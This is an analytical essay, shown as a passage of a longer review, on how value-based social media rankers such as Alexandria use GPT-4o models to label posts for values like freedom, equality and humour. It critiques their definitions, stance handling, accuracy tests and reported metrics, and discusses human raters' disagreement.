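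The argument is therefore sound for any feed that applies one definition to everyone, but it is weaker against a browser extension whose users can read the definition and decide whether to use it.

### Three ways to avoid choosing one definition

A designer could offer several definitions of freedom, each with its own label, and use MacCallum's formula to decide what to specify in each. In a dispute over compulsory vaccination, one definition could be "people's freedom from medical treatment they don't want" and another "vulnerable people's freedom to go out without fear of infection". Users could then pick the one they mean, or both.

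Whichever entry kept the plain name "freedom" would still look like the standard one. Also, if the labels for two kinds of freedom correlated strongly, Alexandria's merging rule would keep only the first one listed. A political choice would then depend on list order, so the designer would have to exempt such entries from merging.

Users could also write their own definitions. Kolluri and colleagues suggest letting them add values to Alexandria, and imagine a "marketplace of values" where people and communities publish values for others to adopt. This leaves the choice to the people whose feeds it affects. The model still has to interpret words like "coercion" or "fair", but users who dislike the result can revise the wording. They can also define freedom as "posts that oppose vaccine mandates". They are entitled to want such posts, but that definition would make "freedom" a filter for one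 political opinion.

The remaining option is to replace broad values with narrower ones, which the Alexandria experiment seems to support. People with access to only one framework gave equality an average weight of 0.50, while people with the full library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the second group may have switched to more specific values, such as tolerance, broadmindedness and care. If so, designers might have little need to define equality.

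Their usage figures suggest instead that the average weight for equality was close to zero mainly because some users upranked it and others downranked it. Of the 44 people with the full library, 16 upranked equality and 13 downranked it. If those 29 had all used the full weight of 1 or -1, the average would be (16 − 13) / 44 = 0.07, which is the figure reported. Equality was also among the ten values that people used most. The weight for "Adding humor" fell too, from 0.72 to 0.45, although the library has no narrower kinds of humour for users to switch to.

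The suggested replacements are not really parts of equality either. A demand for equal pay may express neither tolerance nor compassion. Freedom is easier to divide, for instance into freedom of the press and freedom to own a gun, but each of these is close to being a topic. For a feed that users control, offering several definitions of the same value therefore seems best, because users can see the choice and the definitions are still general enough to apply to many topics.

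### Mentioning, supporting, opposing and mocking

Even with an agreed definition, the model has to identify how a post treats the value. A post can support freedom, oppose it, make fun of it, or mention it without taking a position, for example by reporting what other people say about it.

*Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) defines value expression as the extent to which a post "expresses attributes associated with a given value". A post attacking equality can have many of these attributes, since it uses the same vocabulary and discusses the same laws as a post defending it. A ranker meant to promote a value needs a stricter criterion, which is whether the post supports that value. The Schwartz-based system uses this criterion, but Alexandria doesn't.

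Four invented posts show how much depends on this:

- A protest: "No boss should be able to sack you for refusing a vaccine. March with us on Saturday."
- A report: "About 2,000 people marched against vaccine rules for hospital staff. Organisers called the rules an attack on freedom. Officials say they protect patients."
- A joke: "The school library has removed 40 novels. At last our children are free from reading."
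- A post on university admissions: "Admit the best students, whatever their race. Reserving places for some groups is unfair to everyone else."

The table gives the labels, from 0 to 2, that a careful person could defend from Alexandria's wording.

| Post | Freedom | Equality | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Report | 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Joke | 0 or 2 | 0 | 0 or 2 |
| Admissions | 0 | 0 or 2 | 0 |

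The protest deserves a 2 because it defends people's right to refuse a vaccine without losing their jobs. Someone might reply, "Since the rule came in, my sister, who has a weak immune system, can finally choose to go back to work." This post also deserves a 2, because it too is about the ability to make free choices. A user who upranks freedom would then see both sides of the argument. The broad definition is even-handed here, but in effect it selects posts about vaccine rules, which may not be what either side wanted.

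The report on the march conveys the organisers' support for freedom but not the writer's. If the label measures the writer's support, it should be 0. If it measures whether the post reflects freedom in any way, 1 or 2 is just as reasonable. A user who downranks freedom because they are tired of slogans could then miss ordinary news about the march.

The joke pretends to welcome the removal of the books but actually criticises it. A reader who understands this will give it a 2 for freedom. A model that misses the irony might give it a 0, because removing books gives nobody a choice. It might also give it a 2 merely because the joke contains the word "free", in which case the label would be right by luck. Relying on the word would fail with a different joke: "A shop asked a man to wear a mask. Pray for him, freedom is dead." The word "freedom" again suggests a 2, but the writer is making fun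 of someone who invokes it, and a reader can't tell from the text whether the writer also thinks little of freedom itself.

Irony often depends on who is speaking. If a campaigner for removing books had written "At last our children are free from reading", it might be a clumsy but sincere boast. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their model labels only a post's content and that knowing the author could change how people interpret it. Knowing the author could also change Alexandria's label for humour. Censorship is a serious subject, so the joke adds humour to a non-humorous context and gets a 2. If the joke came from a satirical account, the context would be humorous and the literal label would be 0.

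The admissions post opposes affirmative action, the practice of giving some preference to members of disadvantaged groups. Its writer asks for the same rules for everyone and appeals to fairness, which almost repeats Alexandria's definition of equality. On that reading, the post gets a 2. A supporter of affirmative action would answer that the same rules don't give everyone the same chance, as in Williams's story of the warriors, and that the post therefore opposes equality. Separate definitions can resolve this, because the post supports "the same rules for everyone" and opposes "extra help for groups with worse chances". Better instructions about irony or support can't help, since the writer's position is already clear.

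### What a zero can mean

Neither system has a label for opposition. On the Schwartz-based scale, 0 means either that the value is absent or that the post contradicts it. Alexandria also uses 0 for unclear cases, and its instructions don't mention opposition at all. Compare the Schwartz-based scale with an imaginary one that runs from -6 to 6:

| Post | Label from 0 to 6 | Label from -6 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
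| Strongly supports equality | 6 | 6 |
| Cake recipe | 0 | 0 |
| Strongly attacks equality | 0 | -6 |

Suppose a user gives equality a weight of 1 and everything else 0. On the existing scale, the recipe and the attack on equality both score 0. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' software breaks ties by keeping X's original order, so if X put the attack above the recipe, it stays there. The user has asked for more equality, but the system can't rank attacks on equality below unrelated posts.

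Jahanbakhsh and colleagues could answer that opposition to one value often appears as support for another. A post that mocks tradition may get a high label for independent thought, which the user can then downrank. But this would also lower posts that praise independent thought and never mention tradition. And a post can express contempt for equality without supporting any other value on the list.

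The scale with negative numbers would push attacks on equality to the bottom of this user's feed. But if another user sets the weight to -1 only because they are tired of the subject, an attack rated -6 scores (-1) × (-6) = 6 and goes to the top of their feed.

A classifier needs two numbers to record both how much a post concerns a value and which side it takes. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, for example, the Reddit communities where tradition was most prominent included r/atheism as well as r/religion and r/AskAPriest. The paper uses one model to estimate the probability that a post or comment expresses a value, whether for or against it. If this exceeds 0.5, another model rates the stance from -1 to 1. Otherwise the text gets no stance score, so a text that doesn't express the value isn't counted as neutral towards it.

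Two numbers would let the user who is tired of posts about equality downrank the whole subject, and let the user who supports equality uprank only the posts that support it. Each post would then need a further judgement, which is difficult to make, since even the two people who checked the stance labels agreed only moderately before they discussed their differences.

### Definitions that change when they move

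Kolluri and colleagues tried to preserve what each framework's authors meant. They removed references to particular platforms and other irrelevant details, but otherwise kept the original phrasing. This worked well for "Caring for Others", which came from the Weibo taxonomy. The original definition covered users who express concern for other people's health and happiness in response to certain posts by tourism boards. They cut the part about tourism boards, so the definition now applies to any post.

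It worked badly for "Spam, Reposts, Bots", which Alexandria defines as "Commenting on the presence of unwanted or automated content". The category comes from the survey of Reddit members behind *Making Online Communities 'Better'* (2021). The wording suits survey answers, because someone who writes that a community has too many bots is commenting on automated content, but it picks out the wrong posts on X. "Half the replies to me today are from bots" fits the definition, while a bot's advertisement for a cryptocurrency doesn't, because it makes no comment on spam. If the model followed the definition, the 19 of 44 users who downranked this entry would have moved complaints about spam down their feeds instead of the spam itself.

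The entry for offensive, abusive and harassing content has the same flaw, with worse consequences. Its definition is "Addressing content or behaviors that are harmful or disrespectful". A woman who posts about the abuse she receives is addressing harmful behaviour. Users who try to avoid abuse could therefore hide posts by its victims.

Each of Hofstede's dimensions has two ends, and a definition of the whole dimension doesn't specify which end a model should look for. Alexandria defines individualism as "The degree to which individuals are integrated into groups", so a post praising close-knit families could get a high label for individualism. It defines uncertainty avoidance as "Society's tolerance for ambiguity and unexpected events", although a society that avoids uncertainty has little tolerance for it.

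These mistakes are easy to correct. For spam, the definition could be "The post is unwanted advertising, repeated material or the output of a bot". The mistakes may also do less harm than the wording suggests, because the model is given the name "Spam, Reposts, Bots" along with the definition and may rely on the name. A designer could test this by giving the model both complaints about bots and real spam, and comparing the labels.

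## How models label posts and how their accuracy is tested

Each research team put these definitions into a prompt for one of OpenAI's general-purpose models rather than training its own. Both teams then compared some of the numbers they got back with ratings by people.

### The two prompts

Alexandria uses GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from 2024. The Schwartz-based system uses the larger GPT-4o, from the same year. The prompts differ too:

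| | Alexandria | Schwartz-based system |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| Values in each prompt | Those the user has activated | All 19 |
| Scale | 0 (absent or unclear), 1 (weak), 2 (strong) | 0 (not at all), 1 (a little) up to 6 (strongly) |
| Examples with labels | None | Two |
| Temperature | 0 | 1 |

Asking the model only about active values saves work, but the extension has to label the feed again when the user activates another value. The model also gets a different list of values for each user. In the experiment by Kolluri and colleagues, people with the full library activated 49 per cent of its values on average, so a typical prompt covered about 38 values. A model might well rate a post differently for equality when tolerance and compassion are on the same list. Kolluri and colleagues don't mention how long the list was when they produced the labels for their accuracy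 test.

Temperature controls how random the model's answers are. At 0, the model picks the most likely answer, so a post gets nearly the same labels every time. At 1, a second run can return a 4 where the first returned a 5. Averaging several runs would reduce this variation but multiply the cost.

The prompt by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues describes only the labels 0, 1 and 6, so the model must infer the others. The two example posts, on women's health research and on the war, give some guidance, but every value labeled above 0 in them belongs to the self-transcendence group, which includes caring and equality. The model therefore gets no example of a post that supports pleasure, power or tradition.

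The evidence on whether examples help is mixed. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) studied when a model can replace human raters and found that four examples improved nearly every model tested. On one set of tasks, the examples brought the spread of the model's scores closer to that of people's. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more tasks and found no overall gain from examples.

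Jahanbakhsh and colleagues published a few of GPT-4o's labels. In one post, the writer describes becoming a vice-president at Amazon after several managers fought to promote them and pay them more, and offers to teach the method. GPT-4o gave this post 6 for achievement, 5 for independent actions, 2 for humility and 0 for wealth. The 6 is hard to dispute, but the 0 is odd for a post about being paid more, unless GPT-4o applied the definition of wealth as control of resources very strictly.

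### What the model receives

Both models receive a post's text, its images and some details of any link, such as the title. If the post quotes another post, the Schwartz-based system adds the quoted text and marks it as a quotation.

Neither model receives the author's name, the author's other posts or any description of the intended audience. This context can matter for irony, as in the joke about the school library, but plain statements can be just as unclear without it. "So proud of our boys today" could be about soldiers or a football team. The author's followers would know which, but the text alone doesn't indicate whether the post is about national security.

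Jahanbakhsh and colleagues label a reply by averaging the labels of all the posts in the conversation. Suppose someone posts a strong defence of equality, which gets a 6, and someone else replies by ridiculing it, which gets a 0. The reply's final label is then 3, so a user who upranks equality will see the ridicule move up. Averaging gives the reply some context, but it also attributes to the reply a value its writer rejects. The model could instead read the whole conversation and label only the last post.

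### Classifiers before language models

Before researchers could prompt a language model to label values, they trained classifiers on texts that people had labelled and tested them on others. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes 9,324 arguments collected from sources such as religious texts, newspaper editorials and political discussions. Three paid online workers labelled each argument for 54 values. In the ValueEval competition, teams built programs to sort such arguments into 20 broader value categories.

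Competitions like this usually report precision and recall. Precision is the share of the texts picked out by the program that really express the value. Recall is the share of the texts expressing the value that the program picks out. A program can get perfect recall by picking out everything, so researchers often combine the two in the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

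F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both precision and recall are high. *Rudolf Christoph Eucken at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (2023) combined three models and reached an F1 of 0.48, against a baseline of 0.42. The most useful of the three compared each argument with a description of the value. *Epicurus at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (2023) likewise added definitions and survey questions to the training material, arguing that values are subjective and need precise definitions. Today's prompts also describe the values to the model, but without training it for the task.

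The F1 of 0.48 isn't comparable with the higher figures for Alexandria, because the ValueEval programs had to choose among 20 categories for arguments that other people had collected, while Kolluri and colleagues chose their test posts with the help of the model they were testing. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also scored a trivial program that assigns every value to every argument, which gives a minimum score that a useful classifier has to beat.

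### Alexandria's accuracy test

Kolluri and colleagues tested 12 of their 78 values. They drew two at random from each framework, which at least prevented them from choosing easy ones. For each value, they selected about 30 posts from users' feeds, spread evenly across the model's labels of 0, 1 and 2. A purely random sample might have contained no posts that expressed a rare value.

Five people in the United States rated each post on the same scale, using the same definition. The average of their ratings is the consensus label, which Kolluri and colleagues rounded to the nearest whole number and treated as the right answer. They then used two main measures:

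- Binary accuracy is the share of posts for which the model and the rounded consensus agree that the value is present (1 or 2) or absent (0).
- Mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's label and the right answer, (1/n) × Σ |label − right answer|, where n is the number of posts. On this scale it can't exceed 2.

For comparison, they calculated how far each person's rating was from the average of the other four.

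| Value | Binary accuracy | Model's error | One person's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and physiological needs | 100.0% | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Self-respect | 90.0% | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Transcendence needs | 88.2% | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| National security | 87.5% | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Care, compassion, empathy | 87.1% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Diversity | 80.0% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Long-term orientation | 76.7% | 0.57 | 0.74 |
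| Invoking emotions in others | 75.0% | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Spam, reposts, bots | 74.2% | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Knowledgeable people | 73.3% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Knowledge, informativeness | 73.3% | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Restraint | 68.8% | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Average | 81.2% | 0.45 | 0.61 |

The model's error was lower than a single human rater's for 10 of the 12 values, all except diversity and restraint. Kolluri and colleagues conclude that the model estimates the strength of a value at least as well as one rater does.

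The table has no row for freedom, equality or humour. The average can't be used to estimate accuracy for these three, because accuracy ranges from 69 to 100 per cent and nothing indicates where in that range they would fall. Even for the tested values, the accuracy figures have wide margins of error. With 30 posts, a measured accuracy of 73 per cent is compatible with a true accuracy of about 56 to 86 per cent.

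The test posts were also easier to label than those in a real feed. Before sampling, Kolluri and colleagues had a model remove posts with sexual, violent or derogatory content, as well as posts that an outsider would struggle to understand. The second filter, which gave low marks to posts that needed outside context or looked like spam, was reasonable because people can't rate what they don't understand. But the extension doesn't remove such posts from a user's feed, so it has to label the in-jokes and fragments of conversations that the test left out.

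The result for "Spam, Reposts, Bots" is especially strange because the filter should have removed most of the spam. The published figures imply that this value was still present by consensus in at least 22 of the 31 remaining posts. Rounding may be partly responsible, since it can make a value "present" when only two of five people see it. If one person rates a post 2, another rates it 1 and the other three rate it 0, the average of 0.6 rounds up to 1.

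### Why the reported recall is too high

Kolluri and colleagues report an average recall of 0.89 and an average precision of 0.85. The recall is misleading because they selected the test posts by the model's own labels. Suppose, for example, that the model flags 20 of 30 test posts (labels them 1 or 2) and people confirm that 17 of them express the value. People also find the value in 2 of the 10 posts it labels 0, so its recall is 17 out of 19, or 0.89. Now suppose that the model labels a feed of 1,000 posts and flags only 50, with the same share of errors among flagged posts and among unflagged posts. It would correctly flag about 43 posts but miss 190 others, so its recall would be about 0.18.

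| | Flagged | Flagged correctly | Not flagged | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sample | 20 | 17 | 10 | 2 | 17 / 19 = 89% |
| Feed | 50 | 42.5 | 950 | 190 | 42.5 / 232.5 = 18% |

The model performs no worse in the feed than in the test, but the feed has far more unflagged posts, so the same miss rate produces many more misses. A user who upranks this value would see mostly relevant posts at the top, but the model would miss about four-fifths of the posts that express the value and leave them further down.

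The assumption that the model flags only 5 per cent of posts won't hold for every value, and recall will be higher for common ones. But most values are rare in posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues labelled 212,663 posts and found that each of Schwartz's 19 values was absent from most of them. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) likewise says that signs of values in text are often indirect and sparse.

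The published columns for recall and precision also seem to be switched. Each value's sample was designed to include about 10 posts that the model didn't flag. For "Knowledgeable People", an accuracy of 73.3 per cent on 30 posts means 8 mistakes. The printed recall of 1.00 and precision of 0.71 would mean that the model flagged 28 of the 30 posts and that all 8 mistakes were false alarms. If the columns are switched back, the model flagged 20 posts, all correctly, and missed the value in 8 of the other 10. Across the table, the printed figures imply between 1 and 14 unflagged posts per value, while switching the columns gives 9 to 11.

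If so, people saw the value in about 43 of the 120 or so test posts that the model labelled 0, so the invented rate of 2 in 10 was too favourable to the model. At the real rates, recall in the feed of 1,000 posts would be about 12 per cent. This estimate is probably too low for rare values, because most of the misses came from entries that people saw in almost every post, such as knowledge and spam. The model had no misses for care or national security.

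The choice of posts also affects the accuracy figure. Two-thirds of the sample were posts the model had flagged, so most test posts expressed the value. A program that marked every value as present in every post would have been right about 70 per cent of the time, compared with the model's 81 per cent.

Weighting each result by how common the label is in real feeds would fix this. Kolluri and colleagues could have done this, because they had already labelled about 48,000 posts when they merged similar values.

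### Is beating one person a good test?

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used a much larger test set of 4,562 posts from X (4,503 according to their appendix), each already rated by at least four people for an earlier study. The selection didn't depend on GPT-4o's labels, so it can't have inflated the results in the same way. On average across the 19 values, GPT-4o's labels differed from the consensus label by 0.95, while one person's rating differed from the average of the others by 1.07. These errors are on a scale from 0 to 6, so they aren't comparable with Alexandria's.

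For equality, GPT-4o's error was 1.16 and one person's was 1.38. The two tied on independent thoughts and independent actions, the nearest values to freedom. Humour isn't one of Schwartz's values, so this test has no result for it either. GPT-4o did worse than one person on novelty, achievement and personal security. The paper's main text lists pleasure instead of personal security, but its table shows GPT-4o ahead on pleasure.

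Both teams treat a lower error than one person's as a sign of a good classifier, but this is a weak test. Suppose that five people rate a post 0, 0, 0, 2 and 2. Each person who chose 0 is 1 away from the average of the other four, and each person who chose 2 is 1.5 away. The average error for one person is therefore

(3 × 1 + 2 × 1.5) / 5 = 1.2.

A machine that rates every post 1 would be off by only 0.2 from the average of all five ratings, 0.8. That is a smaller error than any of the raters had, even though the machine ignores the post's content. Under Alexandria's rules its error would be zero, although none of the five people gave the post a 1. This is because Kolluri and colleagues compared their model with the rounded average, which here is 1, but compared people with unrounded averages.

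The example is extreme, but a machine that gives middling answers has an advantage whenever people disagree. Suppose that n people rate a post, and that their ratings scatter around a true average with a standard deviation of σ. If the machine misses the true average by b, the expected squared errors are:

- for one person, σ² + σ²/(n − 1)
- for the machine, b² + σ²/n

With five raters, the two are equal when b is about 1.02σ, so the machine can be as far from the true average as a typical rater and still tie with that rater. This is because a person's rating is compared with the average of only the other four, which is less reliable than the average of all five used for the machine.

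Calderon and colleagues proved a related result about their own test, which also compares a model with one person at a time. The best possible machine for that test gives the average rating on a numerical scale, or the majority's choice among categories. They also found a real case similar to the machine that always answers 1. In a set of ratings of computer-written summaries, people had given the top score for factual consistency 89 per cent of the time. Mistral did best on their measure, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. It did well because it also gave the top score most of the time. Calderon and colleagues see this as a real form of agreement that correlation doesn't capture, but they offer a correction for such lopsided ratings.

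Ratings of values could be lopsided too. If most posts don't express a value, a model that nearly always answers 0 will have a small error but be useless for finding the posts that do. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues partly address this with a second measure, root mean squared error, which counts large misses more heavily. GPT-4o's error on this measure was 1.45, and one person's was 1.74. That is reassuring, but squaring the errors still favours a model that gives ratings near the middle. Comparing GPT-4o with a model that gives every post the same rating would show how much of its advantage comes from avoiding extreme ratings.

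GPT-4o would be cheaper than paying one person to label each post, and on most of the 19 values its labels would be at least as close to average opinion as that person's. But ranking a feed requires a model that can distinguish a post that supports equality from one that doesn't, and a low average error doesn't guarantee that.

### A stricter test

Omar and colleagues propose a test that rewards a model only if its ratings follow people's ratings from one item to the next. It relies on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Applied to posts, the test would work as follows:

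1. Draw a random sample of posts, and three people's ratings for each.
2. Calculate the agreement among the three people, R_h.
3. Replace one of the three ratings with the model's, and calculate the agreement again, R_m.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times. The model passes if R_m + 0.1 × (1 − R_h) is greater than R_h in at least 95 per cent of the rounds.

The added term allows a small drop in agreement. If people's agreement is 0.6, the model can replace one person and still pass as long as agreement stays above 0.56. A model that gives every post the same label would normally fail, because its ratings don't rise and fall with the people's ratings.

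Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including some of Google's Gemini 3 series and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on 20 sets of human ratings. With the standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and task. Choosing the best of several prompts for each combination raised the number to 95. The task mattered more than the model. All the models passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasiveness, loneliness or hate speech.

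This weakens the support that Kolluri et al. and Jahanbakhsh et al. both draw from earlier research, in which language models agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other. That research is encouraging, but a good result for one concept doesn't show that a model will do well on another. A model that can judge restaurant reviews may still mislabel posts for equality, so each value needs its own test.

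Such tests would be cheap. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough. Alexandria's raters received $3 for rating about 30 posts, or roughly 10 cents per rating. At that price, three ratings for each of 100 posts would cost about $30 per value, or $2,340 for the whole library, before recruitment fees. The Schwartz-based system wouldn't need new ratings, because its test posts already have at least four each.

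### Irony, groups of raters and languages

The tasks used by Omar and colleagues include recognising irony, which causes many of the problems in labelling jokes and sarcastic posts. The people who labelled the irony dataset agreed only weakly, with an alpha of 0.20. When one of Google's Gemini models or OpenAI's GPT models replaced one person, agreement stayed between 0.19 and 0.24. With the smallest open models, which anyone can download, it fell to around zero. The better models therefore seem to be about as inconsistent as people at recognising irony. Humour would need a separate test, since humour and irony often occur separately.

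A model can also match raters as a whole while disagreeing with some of them. Omar and colleagues used safety ratings of a chatbot's conversations from people whose age, education, gender and race were known. Four models passed when the test combined all the raters, but three of the four failed among Latinx raters when the test was repeated separately for 13 groups. A model that labels values could likewise have a low average error but regularly be wrong about what one group considers respectful or offensive.

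Jahanbakhsh and colleagues worry about a bias towards Western values, which earlier research has found in popular language models. A post praising a son who took the job his parents chose for him may express tradition, respect and caring to one reader but only a lack of independence to another. If GPT-4o favours the second reading, it will give the post low labels for all three values, and users who uprank tradition may not see it.

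What models write shows some evidence of such a leaning. Epstein and colleagues describe research by Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha (2025), who had language models rewrite constructive comments from homophobic and Islamophobic threads. Human raters found that the new versions expressed conservation values less and concern for others more. But this doesn't necessarily mean that models overlook conservation values when labeling posts.

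Jahanbakhsh and colleagues think this bias is hard to detect in labels because there is no objectively right label to compare them with. But the group-by-group test only needs several raters from each country, whose agreement with each other sets the standard for the model. Alexandria's raters all lived in the United States, so we can't tell from its results whether the labels suit users elsewhere. The same check is needed for each language, since both prompts are in English and neither paper reports accuracy by language.

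## When people disagree about what a post expresses

The accuracy tests for both systems treat the average of several people's ratings as the right label. That makes sense if people mostly see the same values in a post. Epstein and colleagues tested whether they do in *Whose Values?* and found little agreement.

One example is a post that reads "Not every disability is visible!" Everyone who rated it agreed that it strongly expressed equality and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some read it as a reminder to be humble about how much we can tell from a stranger's appearance. Others saw little humility in it, and neither reading is a mistake.

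### Collecting the ratings

The posts came from the X feeds of 281 Americans who roughly matched the country in age, ethnicity, gender and party. Epstein and colleagues dropped posts that were private, hard to understand or unsuitable for raters. They then used GPT-4o to find posts likely to express each of Schwartz's 19 values, because a random sample would have contained few examples of the rarer ones.

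In a second survey, 1,079 Americans rated 5,211 of these posts from 0 to 6. Each person rated 30 posts for all 19 values, giving 32,370 sets of ratings, and a typical post had six raters. Before starting, everyone practised on four invented posts that clearly expressed particular values, and they couldn't continue until they chose the right answers. They then took a test on four more posts, and anyone with fewer than two right answers had to leave. The pass mark was low, but everyone who passed had at least received an explanation of the values.

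The survey's design may have increased disagreement. Raters first judged broad groups of values, then saw individual values only from the groups they thought the post expressed. Someone who sees no self-transcendence in a post never rates it for equality, caring or tolerance, so one different answer about a group can produce several disagreements about individual values.

### How much people agree

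Epstein and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman rank correlation. For each post, they put one person's 19 ratings in order from strongest to weakest, did the same for another person, and compared the two orders. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and -1 means the reverse order. If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's two ranks. For example, two people might both rank equality first and caring second, while one puts tolerance third and humility fourth and the other does the opposite. The differences are then 0, 0, 1 and 1, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Tied ratings share the average of their ranks, and ρ is then the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

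The table shows how well one person's ratings matched various others, averaged over posts:

| One person compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| One other person | 0.201 |
| The consensus of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on consensus labels | 0.294 |
| A personalised model | 0.334 |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a task. Here the examples were 600 posts on which people agreed unusually well, each paired with its average rating. The resulting model matched individuals' ratings about as well as the average rating from eight or more other people did.

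All five correlations are low, but Epstein and colleagues call the measure extremely conservative. Most ratings are 0, so raising one rating from 0 to 1 lifts that value above all the others still at 0. If one person sees only a little caring in a post and another sees only a little tolerance, they agree on 17 of the 19 values, yet their correlation is about -0.06. If both rate every value 0, the correlation is undefined, so their perfect agreement is left out of the average. Epstein and colleagues therefore use the figures only to compare people and models with one another.

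They also describe the measure as a lower bound on agreement, but that claim is too strong because rank correlation ignores the size of the ratings. On this measure, someone who rates a post 6 for equality, 3 for caring and 0 for every other value agrees perfectly with someone who rates it 2, 1 and 0.

### Why GPT-4o can be both better and worse than a person

Epstein and colleagues found that people agree less with GPT-4o than with one another. This seems to contradict the validation by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, who used ratings from the same study and found that GPT-4o was closer to the consensus than a single person was.

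Both can be true, because average error measures distance from the consensus on each value, while rank correlation here measures whether a model and an individual put the values in the same order. An invented post with two raters shows how far apart the two can be:

| | Equality | Caring | Humility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Second person | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
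| Model | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The two people put the values in the same order, so their correlation is 1, although their ratings are 3 points apart. The model's ratings are only 1.5 points from the average, but they put the values in the opposite order, so the model's correlation with each person is -1.

The instructions also differed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues told GPT-4o to count only support for a value, while under the prompt that Epstein and colleagues print, either support or opposition counts. The fine-tuned model did better than a single person on both measures, with an average distance from the consensus of 0.76 compared with 1.11.

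If a user upranks only equality, the software has to rank posts correctly by how strongly they express equality. Neither figure directly measures how well a model does this. The correlations in the table compare different values within one post, so a model could do well on them and still rank the posts badly.

### Which values people dispute

Epstein and colleagues also calculated how far a typical person's rating was from the average of the other raters:

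| Value | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Caring | 1.62 |
| Humility | 1.62 |
| Responsibility | 1.51 |
| Equality | 1.39 |
| Independent actions | 1.12 |
| Independent thoughts | 1.10 |
| Power | 0.65 |
| Personal security | 0.41 |

Equality is the fourth most disputed of the 19 values, and the two kinds of freedom are near the middle. The lowest-ranked values may be more disputed than they look. Raters seldom saw personal security in a post, and a value that nearly everyone rates 0 will show little disagreement even if people disagree about the few posts that express it.

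GPT-4o also had difficulty identifying humility. For 18 of the values, people rated posts in which GPT-4o had found the value clearly higher than other posts. For humility, the average ratings were 1.43 and 1.35, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People who understand the values in the same way can still disagree about which ones a post expresses. One post was about an American football player who thanked his fourth-grade teacher after a team drafted him. One rater wrote that "it's important to thank those who inspire us", which Epstein and colleagues interpret as a sign that the rater saw caring and responsibility in the post. Another wrote that the story was about the player's success, which points to achievement. A more precise definition of achievement wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the raters differ over which part of the story matters.

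For 8 of the 19 values, people who held a value more strongly were also more likely to see it in posts: power, wealth, achievement, novelty, independent thoughts, independent actions, personal security and societal security. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their values onto what they read. Another possible explanation is that some people give high ratings whether a survey asks about themselves or about posts, but that habit should have affected all 19 values. Equality isn't among the eight, so this study gives no evidence that people who care about equality see more of it.

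### Predicting one person's reading

Epstein and colleagues built their personalised model to predict how a particular person would rate a post. It works as follows:

1. In an earlier study, 51 people rated the same 30 posts for all 19 values, which made 570 pairs of a post and a value.
2. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the average rating. This left only the amount by which each person was above or below the others.
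3. They then used principal component analysis, a method for finding the main patterns in a table of numbers, to see which of these differences tend to occur together. People who see a lot of tradition in one post might, for example, see little independent thought in another.
4. From each of the 25 largest patterns they took the pair that stood out most and made it a question, such as how far a certain post reflects equality. All 1,079 raters answered these 25 calibration questions.
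5. For each value, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of 500 decision trees. A tree reaches its prediction by a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether the fine-tuned model's label is above 3 and whether the person's answer to a certain question is above 4.
6. For a new post, the forest combines the fine-tuned model's 19 labels with the person's 25 answers and predicts that person's rating.

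The 25 patterns account for 86 per cent of the variation in disagreement. But the largest 25 patterns would account for at least half of the variation in any group of 51 people, because at most 50 patterns remain once the averages are subtracted.

Four of the questions are about equality. One uses a post announcing a White House programme of research on women's health. The question was included because people's ratings of the post differed so much. The prompt by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues uses an announcement of the same programme as one of its examples, so it gives GPT-4o a single answer where people disagree.

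Seven values have no question, including humility and responsibility, although these are two of the three most disputed. The forests still changed humility more than any other value, by 0.77 points on average, so they must have predicted people's views of humility largely from answers about other values.

### What personalisation adds

People agreed with the personalised model 66 per cent more than with another person (correlations of 0.334 and 0.201). Most of that gain doesn't come from personalisation, since the fine-tuned model, which gives everyone the same labels, already reaches 0.294. Personalisation adds the remaining 0.040, an improvement of about 14 per cent over the fine-tuned model.

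Some of the forests' improvement over the fine-tuned model could come from extra data rather than the personal answers. The forests learned from ratings of 3,000 posts, while the fine-tuned model learned from 600, and the comparison doesn't include forests trained without the personal answers.

Epstein and colleagues also tested the model on new posts, but only with raters whose judgements of other posts were in the training data. Two people will rarely give the same 25 answers, so the answers can almost identify a rater, and a forest can learn how that rater tends to judge posts. Predictions could be less accurate for a new user who has answered only the 25 questions. Testing the model on people left out of the training data would show whether they are.

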